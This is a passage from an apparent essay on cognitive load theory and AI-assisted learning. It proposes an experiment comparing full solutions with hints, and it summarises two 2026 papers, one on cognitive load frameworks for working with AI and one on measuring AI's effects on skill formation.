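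An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving some students a full solution followed by a similar problem to solve alone, and others only hints and questions. The theory predicts that, on complex material, beginners would learn more from the solutions and people who know the subject would learn more from the hints. If beginners learned more from the hints instead, that would be evidence against the theory, as the productive-failure experiments are. The similar problem is essential because without it students could skip the solution, as the people who let the AI write all their code apparently did.

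*Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cognitive load framework for people working with AI, and extends the idea of overload from people to machines. Its co-authors include Fred Paas, who introduced the nine-point effort scale. The experiment above would be a fair test of the human side of any such framework, as long as the researchers counted the interacting elements for each group of students beforehand and measured load during the lesson.

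*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes a larger study in which researchers would vary whether an AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or evaluation. With participants' consent, they would link records of AI use to tests that participants take alone. AI companies can already see what people do with their products, but not whether those people could do the work without them. Fan says that nobody has shown that AI is eroding skills across the population, and that existing data can't answer the question. The experiments with fractions and Trio can't answer it either, because they lasted about an hour at most.
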